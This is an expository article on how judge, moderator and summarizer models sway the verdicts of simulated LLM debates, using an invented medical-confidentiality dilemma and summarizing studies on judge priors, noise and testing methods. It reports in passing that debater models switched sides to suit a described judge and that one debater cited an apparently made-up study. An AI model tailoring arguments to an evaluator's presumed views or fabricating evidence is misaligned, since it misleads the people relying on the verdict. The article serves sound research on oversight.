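# How judge and moderator models shape the outcome of simulated debates

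## What do judges, moderators and summarizers do in a simulated debate?

In a simulated debate, two or more language models, called debaters, argue about a question in writing, usually from positions that a prompt assigns to them. Researchers run these debates to get more accurate answers from models, to imitate how a group of people deliberates, or to set several moral views against each other on a contested question. Each debater runs on an underlying language model, called the base model (such as a version of GPT or Claude), and speaks for a persona, which is the moral view or social role described in its prompt. A single base model can play every part. Everything the debaters write goes into a transcript.

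A debate transcript can be many pages long and may not settle anything, so many systems add another model to state a conclusion. An arbiter is any model whose output the user takes as the debate's conclusion, or verdict. A judge is an arbiter that picks a winner or scores the arguments. A moderator manages the exchange while it runs and may also draft the group's conclusion. A summarizer works only after the exchange has ended, writing up what the debaters said.

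### From a human judge to a model

Debate between AI systems began as a proposed training method. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced it in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they could not check directly. Two agents receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which agent won. The judge's instruction could be as brief as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Training rewards each agent for winning. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that claim holds, honesty is the best way to win.

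In the same paper, Irving and colleagues suggested saving human time by using a model trained to predict the human judge's decisions. Their one experiment used an image classifier as judge. The classifier saw six pixels of a handwritten digit and named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing the pixels, it chose the correct digit for 88.9% of the images. Because the experimenters knew every digit in advance, they could count the judge's mistakes. They were more guarded about ethics, granting that it is "easy to be skeptical that debate works for complex moral questions".

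From 2023, multi-agent systems prompted general-purpose language models to act as judges. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) did this for translation and arithmetic puzzles, though its judge's prompt begins with "You are a moderator". Papers in this field use such labels loosely, so it is safer to identify a model's role by what it reads and writes. Other systems had no judge. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Du and colleagues in which several copies of a model criticized one another's reasoning over several rounds and arrived at a shared answer.

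Two other changes that matter for moral debates came with the switch from a human judge to a prompted model. The verdict is the final output of a simulated moral debate, whereas in the 2018 design it was a signal for training agents that could later answer questions without debating. The 2018 agents also chose their own answers and were free to agree, while a debater with a persona defends its assigned view whatever its base model would otherwise answer. The argument that honesty wins therefore does not apply to a debate between assigned moral views.

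### One debate, from prompt to transcript

In an invented case, a man learns from his doctor that he has a serious infection that he could pass to his partner. He refuses to tell her and asks the doctor to keep quiet. May the doctor break his confidence to warn her?

The user writes out the question and sets up three personas. The consequentialist judges actions by their results. The duty-based ethicist holds that some obligations, such as keeping a confidence, bind us even when breaking them would have better results. The care ethicist starts from the relationships between the people involved and the needs of those who depend on others.

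Working systems use similar casts. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), which describes group discussions for ethics students, combined care, duty-based and pragmatic ethics and gave each view a character. The care ethicist is a social welfare student who has volunteered in the community, and the duty-based ethicist is a philosophy student with a background in political science. The research team also agreed on three general ideas that each persona should contribute at every stage. Designers can thus decide much of what debaters argue before any arbiter reads the debate.

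In the opening round of the confidentiality debate, the consequentialist argues for warning the partner because the harm to her is serious and a warning would probably prevent it. The duty-based ethicist argues for silence because patients confide in doctors expecting confidentiality, and this patient has not released the doctor from that obligation. The care ethicist wants the doctor to help the man tell his partner himself, offer to be in the room, and warn her only if he still refuses by a date they have discussed.

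Then they answer each other. The duty-based ethicist appeals to consequences too, pointing out that patients who expect disclosure may avoid testing, which would leave more partners at risk. The consequentialist replies that rare and well-publicized exceptions would put off few patients, and asks the care ethicist what happens to the partner during the delay. After two rounds, three positions remain: warn the partner now, keep silent, or help the patient first and warn the partner if that fails.

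### Four ways to close the debate

Tillmann's *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) found that most systems end with a majority vote, a judge or a consensus. An arbiter can turn the confidentiality transcript into a conclusion in four main ways.

| Way of closing | What the arbiter reads | What its prompt asks for | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge names a winner | The whole transcript | Which debater made the best case | One position, often with brief reasons |
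| A judge rules on each exchange | One challenge and the reply to it | Whether the challenge or the reply holds up | The rulings, or the positions as the debaters revised them |
| A moderator drafts and the debaters accept or reject | Final positions, then objections | One text that all the debaters could accept | The text, sometimes with the votes |
| A summarizer writes up the transcript | The whole transcript or the last statements | An account of what the debaters said | The summary |

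Naming a winner is the simplest task. The judge reads both rounds and writes, for instance, that the care ethicist won because that proposal protects the partner and still gives the patient a chance to act. The other two positions drop out unless the judge mentions them. The outcome depends heavily on the prompt, since "the best case" might mean the most successful rebuttals or the most convincing conclusion. A judge provides a clear stopping rule, as Tillmann notes, but it also leaves the decision to a single entity, so any flaw in the judge directly affects the result.

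Some judges rule on each exchange in turn. Such a judge compares the objection that patients will avoid testing with the reply that exceptions would be rare, decides which one stands, and moves on to the next pair. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) uses this pattern, with a judge that never sees the personas and may leave a point unresolved. The debaters must revise their positions after each set of rulings, so an early ruling affects everything they argue later, even if the user never sees a declared winner.

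When the moderator drafts a text and the debaters vote on it, the debaters can influence the wording. The moderator might propose that the doctor give the patient two weeks to tell the partner, offer to help, and warn her if the patient hasn't told her by then. The duty-based ethicist might accept on condition that the doctor tells the patient about the deadline at the start. The moderator then revises the draft and puts it to a vote.

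Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, tested this procedure on moral dilemmas. Their debaters spoke for three stakeholders: the person who must decide, the person most affected, and a third party. They argue that no experiment can refute a moral claim, so they had the debaters vote on a single proposal, whereas a scientific system would rank hypotheses. When the debaters had a fixed list of actions and the moderator drafted nothing, only 6% of debates ended in full agreement. When the moderator showed the debaters a first synthesis, none of them rejected it outright, but no debate reached full agreement because every debater wanted a different change. The moderator then worked the requested changes into a second proposal, which all three debaters accepted in 78 of 82 debates (95%).

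That figure leaves out 18 of the experiment's 100 debates, which never produced a synthesis to vote on. In the last stage, the moderator answered the objections, but the debaters also lost the option of accepting with modifications. Some of the jump in agreement may come from removing that option. Cooper and Velásquez caution that agreement reached this way is not the consent of real stakeholders.

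A drafter influences the outcome even when the debaters vote on the draft. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), a model called the Secretary drafts a short constitution, and the debaters vote for or against each numbered sub-point. When drafting, the Secretary sees the debaters' final arguments and its own earlier map of where they agreed and clashed, but not their original proposals. It is prompted to compress this material into two to four articles. The debaters cannot vote on a clause that the Secretary left out.

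A summarizer has the most limited role, because it reports the arguments without naming a winner. In the confidentiality case, it might report that all three debaters wanted the doctor to urge the patient to speak, but disagreed about what the doctor may do if the patient refuses. It still has to choose whether to put the agreement or the disagreement first and how much space to give each argument, and a user with little time may take the opening sentence as the result.

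Arbiters can also control when a debate stops. In the simulated decision conferences of *Finding Common Ground* (2025), a judge model checks whether the participants agree, and the moderator uses the result to either let them continue or move them to the next stage. Debaters can also end a debate themselves. The prompt in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) has two debaters state one of five verdicts in every round, and the debate ends once their verdicts match.

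### An arbiter in working software

Plurals, a Python library for building simulated deliberations, has an arbiter, called the Moderator, whose settings are public. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025) divides the system into Agents, which are the debaters; Structures, which determine who reads whose answers; and Moderators. The Moderator is a separate model that takes no part in the deliberation. By default it only summarizes, so it is a summarizer in the terms used above. Every structure accepts a Moderator, but the setting is empty unless the user fills it, according to the technical documentation, Plurals' *Deliberation Module*.

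A user who adds a Moderator can choose its base model, persona, task, and instructions for combining the answers it reads. Depending on these choices, the Moderator can do much more than summarize. According to the package's own description, it can "aggregate, filter, or synthesize" what the agents produce. In one example from Ashkinaze and colleagues, twenty simulated citizens suggest ways to encourage recycling, and a Moderator with a persona built around creative thinking is told to select the most novel ideas, leaving out the rest.

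If the user sets the Moderator's instructions to "auto", the model writes its own instructions based on the task and then follows them. For the confidentiality case, it might write that a good moderator puts the safety of third parties first. That instruction would tilt the conclusion toward a warning, even though no person wrote it and the user may never read it.

In one experiment, ten simulated conservatives described what they would want from a solar panel company, and a Moderator instructed to write as an advertising copywriter turned their answers into a 50-word product idea. Real conservatives preferred these ideas in 88% of comparisons with ideas that the same base model wrote alone with the same instructions, so the gain probably came from the simulated conservatives' answers.

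In the other experiment, Ashkinaze and colleagues gave Moderators a value to protect, either avoiding environmental harm or avoiding physical harm, and asked them to refuse any task that conflicted with it. The Moderators decided correctly in 91% of 360 trials, so a short passage in a prompt was enough to set the standard they applied. However, the researchers had written each task to violate one value and not the other, so every decision had a right answer, unlike in a dispute over confidentiality.

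### Why a slanted verdict is hard to notice

On an arithmetic problem, a judge's biases show up in its score because its verdicts disagree with the answer key, but the confidentiality question has no answer key. Suppose a judge names the consequentialist as the winner in ninety runs out of a hundred. That debater may have argued better, or "warn her" may be the prior leaning of the judge's base model, the answer it would have given before reading any debate. Nobody can mark any single verdict as an error, since thoughtful people hold that view and the transcript contains respectable reasons for it. Tillmann makes the same point about methods of closing a debate, which are much harder to compare on tasks without a reference answer because there is no measure that everyone accepts.

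Irving and colleagues worried about human judges for a related reason. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion rather than by whether its reasoning is valid. In the digit game, a debater could back a claim by revealing a pixel. The consequentialist and the duty-based ethicist have no comparable evidence to reveal, so a judge that starts out on one side may find nothing in the transcript that forces it to change its position.

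The wording of the conclusion can make the arbiter's influence harder to see. A typical closing line might read, "After two rounds of discussion, the group concluded that the doctor should warn the partner." One model wrote that line, but it attributes the conclusion to the group. The same attribution appears in prompts inside the systems. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) contains a prompt that asks debaters to reply AGREE or DISAGREE to a final answer described as "generated by the discussion". A user who reads only the closing line has no reason to suspect that another arbiter, given the same transcript, might have concluded something else. Reading the whole transcript only partly helps, because it records what the debaters wrote but not the arbiter's prior leaning.

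## How can one tell whether the debate or the judge produced the conclusion?

A verdict for disclosure in the confidentiality debate does not show whether the arguments or the judge's prior leaning produced it. To separate the two, it helps to first work out how a faultless judge would decide, because even that judge's verdict depends partly on its prior leaning.

### An ideal judge with a prior leaning

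Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to apply to odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A judge that gives a 90% probability to "the doctor should warn the partner" has odds of 9 to 1. After the debate, the rule gives:

odds after the debate = odds before the debate × strength of the arguments

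The strength of the arguments is how likely they would be if disclosure were right, divided by how likely they would be if it were wrong. Suppose they are three times as likely if disclosure is wrong. The ratio is then one third, and the judge's odds fall from 9 to 1 (90%) to 3 to 1 (75%), so it still rules for disclosure. To reverse the verdict, the arguments would have to be more than nine times as likely if disclosure is wrong. A judge that started at 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) and reasoned just as correctly from the same transcript would end at 33% and rule for silence.

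In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) use this model in their theory of when debate leads to true answers. They take logarithms so that the strengths add instead of multiplying. The judge's final position is its starting position, plus the total strength of the arguments on one side, minus the total on the other. If the totals are equal, the judge ends where it began. Many moral dilemmas attract debate because both sides have good arguments. When those arguments are perfectly balanced, even an ideal judge can only return its prior leaning.

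The sum is correct only if each argument is independent evidence. In the confidentiality debate, the worry that patients will avoid testing might appear three times in different words. An ideal judge would count it once, but a judge that counted it three times, at a strength of three each time, would move from 9 to 1 in favour of disclosure to 3 to 1 against.

Kovařík and Carey also describe a judge with a biased prior. Their unbiased judge starts from the true probabilities of the possible states of the world and updates on each piece of evidence to reach its final belief. The biased judge starts from the wrong probabilities but does everything else correctly. The debaters' rewards depend on how close their answers are to the judge's final belief, so the bias also affects which answers are rewarded. The paper leaves open how much bias a debate can tolerate before the wrong side wins.

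The model fits moral debates less well than factual ones because a dilemma has no known set of true probabilities to start from. An observer can establish that two judges have different priors, but not which of them is biased. Kovařík and Carey's judge also treats the evidence as though nobody had selected it, whereas debaters choose their arguments. In a debate between personas, someone was always going to argue for silence, so the presence of those arguments is no evidence that silence is right. An ideal judge would consider only whether they were better than it should have expected. The ratio of three used above is only an illustration, and nobody can calculate the ratio for a real transcript. The model does suggest things to vary in an experiment, beginning with the judge's starting point and the arguments it reads.

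### Five tests

Each of these tests changes one part of the process and checks whether the verdict changes with it.

| Test | What stays the same | What changes | What a changed verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the judge the question with no transcript | Judge and question | Whether the judge reads a debate | The debate affected the answer |
| Give the transcript to another judge | Transcript | Judge | The outcome depends on who judges |
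| Rerun the debate | Judge, debaters and personas | What the debaters happen to write | The outcome depends on the particular run |
| Swap which model argues which side | Judge, question and pair of models | Which model defends each position | One model's skill at arguing matters |
| Have the judge reread the transcript | Everything | Nothing | The judge's verdicts are noisy |

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compares model judges' accuracy with and without a debate transcript. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. With only the question and two possible answers, the judges were right 48% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. After a debate they were right 76% of the time, so the improvement came from the debates.

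On moral questions, a judge usually leans toward one verdict before the debate begins. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, models gave verdicts on 1,000 everyday dilemmas posted online by people asking whether they had behaved badly. Before seeing any other model's view, GPT-4.1 cleared the poster in 78.8% of cases in one set of debates and 84.9% in another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 55% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 51%. If these models served as judges, they would start with quite different leanings.

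A judge may also change its answer just because it is asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, asked copies of GPT-4o to reconsider multiple-choice answers without showing them any other copy's answer or reasoning, and 37% of the answers changed. The copies had disagreed on these questions, so the questions were probably harder than average. The wording of the request also mattered. On a second set of questions, a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, and an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7%. The models in that study were debaters, but it makes sense to ask judges the no-transcript question several times too, in the same words as the question that follows the debate.

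Another precaution is to replace the debate with irrelevant text of the same length. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, did this with debaters discussing political and social questions that have no correct answer. When two debaters pushed back against each other, a real argument lowered a model's agreement with its own earlier statement more than filler did. The arguments had some effect, then, even though over 90% of the debaters' final choices matched their initial ones. An experiment that recorded only the final choice would have missed most of that effect, just as recording only a judge's verdict would miss a move from 90% to 75%.

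Researchers can also remove part of a transcript to see whether the verdict changes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, showed judges a proposed solution to a coding or logic problem, sometimes with a defence by the model that wrote it and sometimes with a critic's response as well. The defence alone made judges more likely to accept both correct and incorrect solutions. Adding a critic improved judgments in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Making the same cuts to the confidentiality debate would show whether the opening statements had already determined the verdict.

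One test is to give the same debate to another judge. When Khan and colleagues gave the same debates to several model judges, the judges differed in how often they chose the right answer. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found a similar dependence on the judge in comparisons of chatbot answers. Of 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other, 12 gave the expected result every time the main judge reread the answers, but only 8 did so with every judge that assessed them.

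Changing the judge can also make little difference. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), seven judges each presided over a tournament between the same four debaters, and six produced identical rankings. Those debaters ranged from the small Mistral 7B to the much stronger Mistral Large, which made them easy to rank. A ranking also combines many verdicts, so disagreements over single debates can cancel out, which doesn't happen when a user wants an answer to one dilemma.

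**New runs and swapped sides.** Rerunning a debate shows how much the conclusion depends on what the debaters happened to write in one run. Swapping sides controls for differences in their skill. Khan and colleagues had each pair of models swap answers and averaged the results, because some answers are easier to defend than others. If "warn the partner" wins whichever model argues for it, the position or the judge explains the result. A model that wins from either side probably does so because it is the more skilled debater. Swapping can't reveal a difference in skill when the same base model plays every debater.

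Swapping the debaters' sides is different from changing the order in which the judge reads their arguments. Khan and colleagues controlled for order separately by having the judge read each debate twice, with the debaters' places in the transcript swapped the second time. Kovařík and Carey suggest, as a rule of thumb, that if reversing the order in which debaters speak greatly changes the result, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

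The same judge can give different verdicts when it rereads an identical text. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that pair. Each judge always gave the same verdict on about a third of the pairs, but departed from its usual verdict more than 20% of the time on eight others. Yagubyan chose pairs whose answers were similar in quality, so these figures probably overstate the noise in easier comparisons.

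Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, reduces this noise but does not remove it. Ayyagari set it to zero, kept the model version fixed and still found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. The changes were concentrated in close calls. On comparisons where the main judge's verdict varied at all, it changed about 40% of the time. A researcher who has the judge read each transcript only once cannot detect these changes. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows formally that a design with a single run cannot measure its own noise, and it uses three runs for that reason.

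### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher runs debates on 100 dilemmas, each with two possible verdicts, and records one judge's verdicts. Giving the same transcripts to a second judge changes 30 verdicts. Rerunning the debates for the first judge changes 8. Having the first judge reread the original transcripts changes 5.

The choice of judge matters more here than the run of the debate. The 8 changes after a rerun include some noise, because a rerun also requires a new judgment. With 100 dilemmas, the gap between 8 and 5 could easily be chance, but the gap between 30 and 5 is too large for that.

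The debates may still have had an effect despite these results. The same debaters with the same personas tend to repeat the same arguments, and those arguments might change the judge's mind in every run. To find out, the researcher has to ask the judge the 100 questions without transcripts. If its answers match the original verdicts on 96 dilemmas, the debates changed very little. If they match on only 60, the debates had a large effect that was similar in each run.

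Subtracting the noise gives only a rough estimate, here 25 changes from the judge and 3 from the new debates, partly because noise can hide differences as well as create them. If the two judges would normally disagree on a dilemma but one gives an unusual verdict, they agree and the researcher counts no change. Assuming both judges are equally noisy and the noise is spread evenly over the dilemmas, the judges truly differ on about 28 dilemmas.

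In practice, a judge's noise is concentrated in close cases. Suppose all the first judge's noise comes from ten dilemmas on which it is equally likely to rule either way. Two of its readings will differ on about five of those ten, which accounts for the 5 changes. A second judge will also disagree with the first on about five of them, whatever its own leanings. The other 25 changes then come from the 90 dilemmas on which the first judge rules consistently, so subtracting 5 from 30 happens to give the right count.

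The larger risk is that the second judge is much noisier than the first. If it contradicts itself on 20 dilemmas when it rereads them, many of the 30 may be due to its own noise, and subtracting the first judge's 5 removes too little. It is better to have both judges read every transcript several times and compare how often each one chooses disclosure. For the close pairs in Yagubyan's study, a majority vote needed 11 readings on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50.

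Published studies have split the variation in judges' scores in a similar way, though for ordinary model answers rather than debates. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) found about 13 times as much variation between judges as between two runs of the same judge. When judges differ that much, more runs of one judge would make the score steadier but no less dependent on the choice of judge.

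*CyclicJudge* (2026) divides the variation in scores into the part due to the judge, the part due to generating a new answer, and a remainder, which includes differences that arise when a judge scores the same answer again. On MT-Bench, a set of general questions for chatbots, the remainder was larger than the variation between judges for all five answering models. On MindEval, the variation between judges was larger than the remainder in four cases out of five. Because the proportions differ so much between tasks, a researcher studying moral debates has to measure them again.

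### What if the judge's side simply has the better arguments?

A judge that favors disclosure before the debate and rules for it afterward may be right on the merits. Its initial view may come from good arguments, since a base model has usually seen the standard cases for and against confidentiality during training. When the duty-based ethicist says that patients may avoid testing, the judge may have already taken that into account. An ideal judge would not count the argument twice, so its view would hardly change. Bias is therefore not proven by a verdict that matches the judge's initial view, or by a view that hardly changes during the debate.

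Changes in a judge's confidence over many dilemmas are more informative. An ideal judge cannot expect a debate to make it more confident in its current view, because if it did, it should already be more confident. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns this principle into a test that needs no agreed answers. The test records a model's confidence before and after it reasons about many questions, and checks whether its starting position predicts the direction of the change. For an ideal reasoner, the slope of that relationship is zero. A positive slope means the model tends to move further toward the side it already favoured.

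He and colleagues tested six models, with three prompts each, on questions from a forum where people invite others to change their minds. When the models reasoned step by step, all 18 slopes were positive and statistically significant. When each model debated a copy of itself, 17 were positive, but only four were significant. Better arguments do not easily explain a positive slope, because a model that knew its side had better arguments should have started out more confident. However, none of these models was judging a debate between others. The test also misses a bad judge that ignores every transcript, because its confidence never changes and its slope is therefore zero.

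Judges with opposed leanings provide a more direct comparison. The confidentiality transcript could go to one judge that starts at 90% for disclosure and another that starts at 10%. If both consider the arguments three times as likely when disclosure is wrong as when it is right, the first drops to 75% and the second to about 4%. Their verdicts still disagree, but both have moved against disclosure, which suggests that the arguments influenced them. If each becomes more confident in its own view, their leanings have probably affected how they read the transcript. The judges need to report probabilities as well as verdicts for these shifts to be visible.

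In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judge debates between two models about specific factual claims. After the debates, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% in the mainstream group and from 62.0% to 69.0% in the sceptical group. Similar gains in both groups are what one would expect if the arguments, rather than the judges' prior views, produced the conclusions. But the two groups started with almost the same accuracy, so their general views divided them only slightly on these claims, and the experiment was a weak test of how judges with opposed leanings respond to the same debate.

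In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used the judge's prompt to give it either a true or a false general belief about each of ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated specific claims. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief it was given was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Debates on the same claims moved the two kinds of judge in opposite directions, each toward the belief it already had. The same pattern appeared in panels of three such judges before they discussed the case with one another.

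Gemini 2.5 Pro responded differently. After the debate, accuracy improved for judges given a true belief and rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for those given a false one. The arguments affected this model's verdicts, but about four in five of its misinformed verdicts were still wrong. A belief written into a prompt may also act partly as an instruction to defend that belief. These results don't show whether a leaning acquired in training would be easier or harder to shift.

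Independent ratings of the arguments offer another check. A researcher could recruit people on both sides of the confidentiality question, so that belief bias doesn't tilt the ratings, and ask them how well each debater answered the others without showing them the judge's verdict. The most useful debates are those where both groups rate the two cases about equally strong. If the judge sides with its prior leaning in nearly all of these debates, better arguments probably don't explain its verdicts. If it rules against its leaning when both groups prefer the other case, the arguments have a substantial effect on its verdicts.

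Both methods work less well when there is no agreed answer. Carro and colleagues could count a move toward the true claim as an improvement. If two opposed judges both move toward disclosure, the transcript has influenced them, but the argument that moved them could be sound or merely persuasive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which used subjective questions, acknowledges that its design could not measure the judge's accuracy.

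Ratings have a deeper problem, because the strength of a moral argument depends partly on the reader's values. Two raters can agree that some patients would avoid testing and that the partner faces serious harm, and still disagree about which consideration should decide the case. The rater who cares more about the promise of confidentiality will find the duty-based ethicist's argument stronger, and the other rater won't be able to point to a mistake. Similarly, a judge's moral leaning and its preference for one side's arguments can be the same thing, in which case comparing verdicts can't separate them.

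## How far do a judge's own views decide the verdict?

One way to look for a judge's influence is to keep a moral question fixed, vary who argues each side, and count how often the same side wins. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using one judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 145 questions with no agreed answer. On an average question, about 85% of the judge's verdicts after a debate went to the same side.

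### The same side keeps winning

The researchers began with 300 questions. Most were short dilemmas from MoralChoice, a collection of both clear-cut and ambiguous cases. The rest were scenarios from cognitive science papers and contested opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models served as debaters: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers first asked each debater for its view on every question several times, in different wordings. They dropped any question on which a model's view changed with the wording, which left 145.

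The judge judged these questions in three formats. In a simultaneous debate, the two debaters write each round without seeing the other's argument for that round. In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first one's latest argument before replying. In a consultancy, one model argues for one side and the judge questions it.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Average agreement | Agreement expected from coin flips |
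|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The paper gives no formula for agreement, but its chart runs from 50% to 100%, which is consistent with agreement being the share of verdicts that went to whichever side won more often. A judge that flipped a coin would score above 50% on this measure, because one side usually gets ahead by luck, especially when there are few flips. In both debate formats, the judge's score was a little under two thirds of the way from the coin-flip score to perfect consistency. In consultancies, it was just under two fifths of the way.

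The simultaneous debates are the most informative because each pair of models argued both sides of every question and the judge read the arguments in both orders. If only the debaters' skill or only the order had mattered, each side would have won about 12 of the 24 verdicts on each question. Skill did make some difference, as o3 still beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 80% of the time after the two models swapped sides. No question had all 24 verdicts on one side. Speaking last also helped in the sequential format, where the second debater won more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings.

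Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs "played a substantial role" in its decisions. They measured the prior leanings of the four debaters but not of the judge, so they inferred the judge's beliefs from the pattern of its verdicts. But easy questions would produce the same pattern. In one scenario, a judge in a criminal case must decide whether to take a large bribe and let the defendant go. In another, a personal trainer can falsely claim to have certifications. A judge with no leaning would probably come down on the same side of these questions every time, because there is so little to say for the other side. The study also dropped questions on which models wavered, which may have removed some of the hardest ones.

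In the same paper, debaters were also more persuasive when they defended the view they had held before the experiment. Better arguments do not easily explain this. When GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own view, without being told which were which, it rated the arguments against that view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

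Carro and colleagues compare this to human lying, which takes effort and often leads to longer, more elaborate stories. A simpler explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' views. A debater that defended its own view would then also be defending the judge's, and could win with weaker arguments. The four debaters shared some priorities, such as obeying the law over keeping a promise whenever the two conflicted, but it is unknown whether Claude 3.5 Haiku has the same priorities. GPT-5-chat also rated each argument in isolation from its debate, and an argument can be clear and well supported yet fail to answer the opponent.

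The judge's prompt may have added to the effect. The judge has to decide both which debater makes the more convincing case and what "the right stance to take" is, but its final answer contains only the stance. Although its instructions are to base the decision on the arguments, a judge that disagrees with the more skilful debater still has to choose between reporting who argued better and reporting what it thinks is right. Asking only who argued better might produce less agreement.

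A judge's views can also affect a debate before it starts, if the debaters think they know those views. Before each sequential debate and consultancy, the researchers gave a debater a description of the judge, written to clash with the debater's own view, and let it choose a side. For example, a model that ranked duty above retribution was told that its judge was vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice. Debaters often switched to the side that such a judge would favour, but rarely switched when they had no description. The real judge had no persona and was instructed to be objective. A debater with an assigned persona can't switch sides, but it could still choose arguments to suit what it expects the judge to believe.

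### Writing the judge's values into the prompt

Giovannelli and Kent avoided the problem of an unknown leaning by choosing the judge's values themselves. The judge in their system, CHAL, gives each side of an exchange a score from 0 to 1 for logic and another for ethics, using a logical standard and an ethical standard that the user has selected. The user also decides how much each score counts:

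combined score = weight of logic × logic score + weight of ethics × ethics score

The two weights add up to 1. The judge rules that the critique is valid if the challenger's combined score is higher than the defender's by at least a set threshold, and that the rebuttal is valid if the defender leads by that much. It leaves closer exchanges unresolved. The threshold appears to be about 0.15, based on two of the published rulings.

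One ruling comes from a debate on free will between an Empiricist, who relies on claims that observation can test, and a Supernaturalist, who believes in a non-physical soul. The Empiricist cited a study in which brain recordings predicted people's decisions more than 90% of the time, and attributed the rest to measurement error. The Supernaturalist asked how anyone could tell measurement error from a choice that nothing had determined. The Empiricist replied that the researchers had measured the error separately and that it matched the remainder.

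The judge scored the Empiricist's reply 0.8 on logic and the Supernaturalist's 0.6. On ethics, it applied a Kantian, duty-based standard that requires respect for people as autonomous agents. It gave the Empiricist 0.3 for denying free will and the Supernaturalist a neutral 0.5. With logic and ethics weighted equally, both sides averaged 0.55 and the point stayed unresolved, although the Empiricist would have won on logic alone. The Empiricist's reply cited a study as "Doe et al. (2024)", which looks like a placeholder that the debater made up, so its high logic score may have rested on evidence that doesn't exist.

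In another exchange, the judge wrote that the Empiricist's evidence from magnetic stimulation of the brain "resolves the critique", but still ruled for the critique because the Supernaturalist's position had the stronger ethical standing.

The same arithmetic applies to the confidentiality debate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge gives a logic score of 0.6 to both the objection that patients will avoid testing and the reply that exceptions would be rare. A judge using a duty-based standard might give the objection 0.8 for ethics and the reply 0.4, so the objection would win by 0.70 to 0.50. A judge using a rule-utilitarian standard, which favours rules that have the best results when people generally follow them, might reverse the two ethics scores. The reply would then win by the same margin, even though the debaters' arguments were identical.

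### Three standards, one question

Giovannelli and Kent tested how much the standard matters by having the Empiricist and the Supernaturalist debate "Does free will exist?" for five rounds. OpenAI's o4-mini played both debaters and the judge. The researchers ran ten debates under each of three standards, and the debaters started with the same beliefs each time.

| Judge's standard | Debates the Empiricist won | Debates the Supernaturalist won | Exchanges left unresolved |
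|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7.8% |
| Logic and duty-based ethics, equally weighted | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 11.8% |
| Duty-based ethics only | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 73.2% |

The debater with the higher average score over all exchanges wins. A debater earns a point for each successful critique or rebuttal and loses a point for each failed defence. Failed challenges and unresolved defences change the score by smaller amounts. The wins in the last row add up to 11, presumably because one debate was a tie.

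Replacing the logical standard with the ethical one changed which side usually won. With only ten debates per standard, the difference between 8 and 10 wins could easily be chance, but chance would rarely produce a difference as large as 8 versus 2.

The reversal is weaker than it looks from the count of wins. Under the ethical standard, each debate contained about 49 exchanges, and the judge decided only about 13 of them. Most exchanges concerned evidence or reasoning, so a standard about duties and respect for persons gave the judge no grounds for preferring either side. The Supernaturalist's average score was 0.18 and the Empiricist's was 0.07. The gap was much larger under logic, where the Empiricist averaged 0.25 and the Supernaturalist −0.07. CHAL also rates the strength of each debater's position from 0 to 1, based on the claims the debater still holds. Both debaters finished at 0.52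 under the ethical standard, while under logic the Empiricist finished at 0.46 and the Supernaturalist at 0.35.

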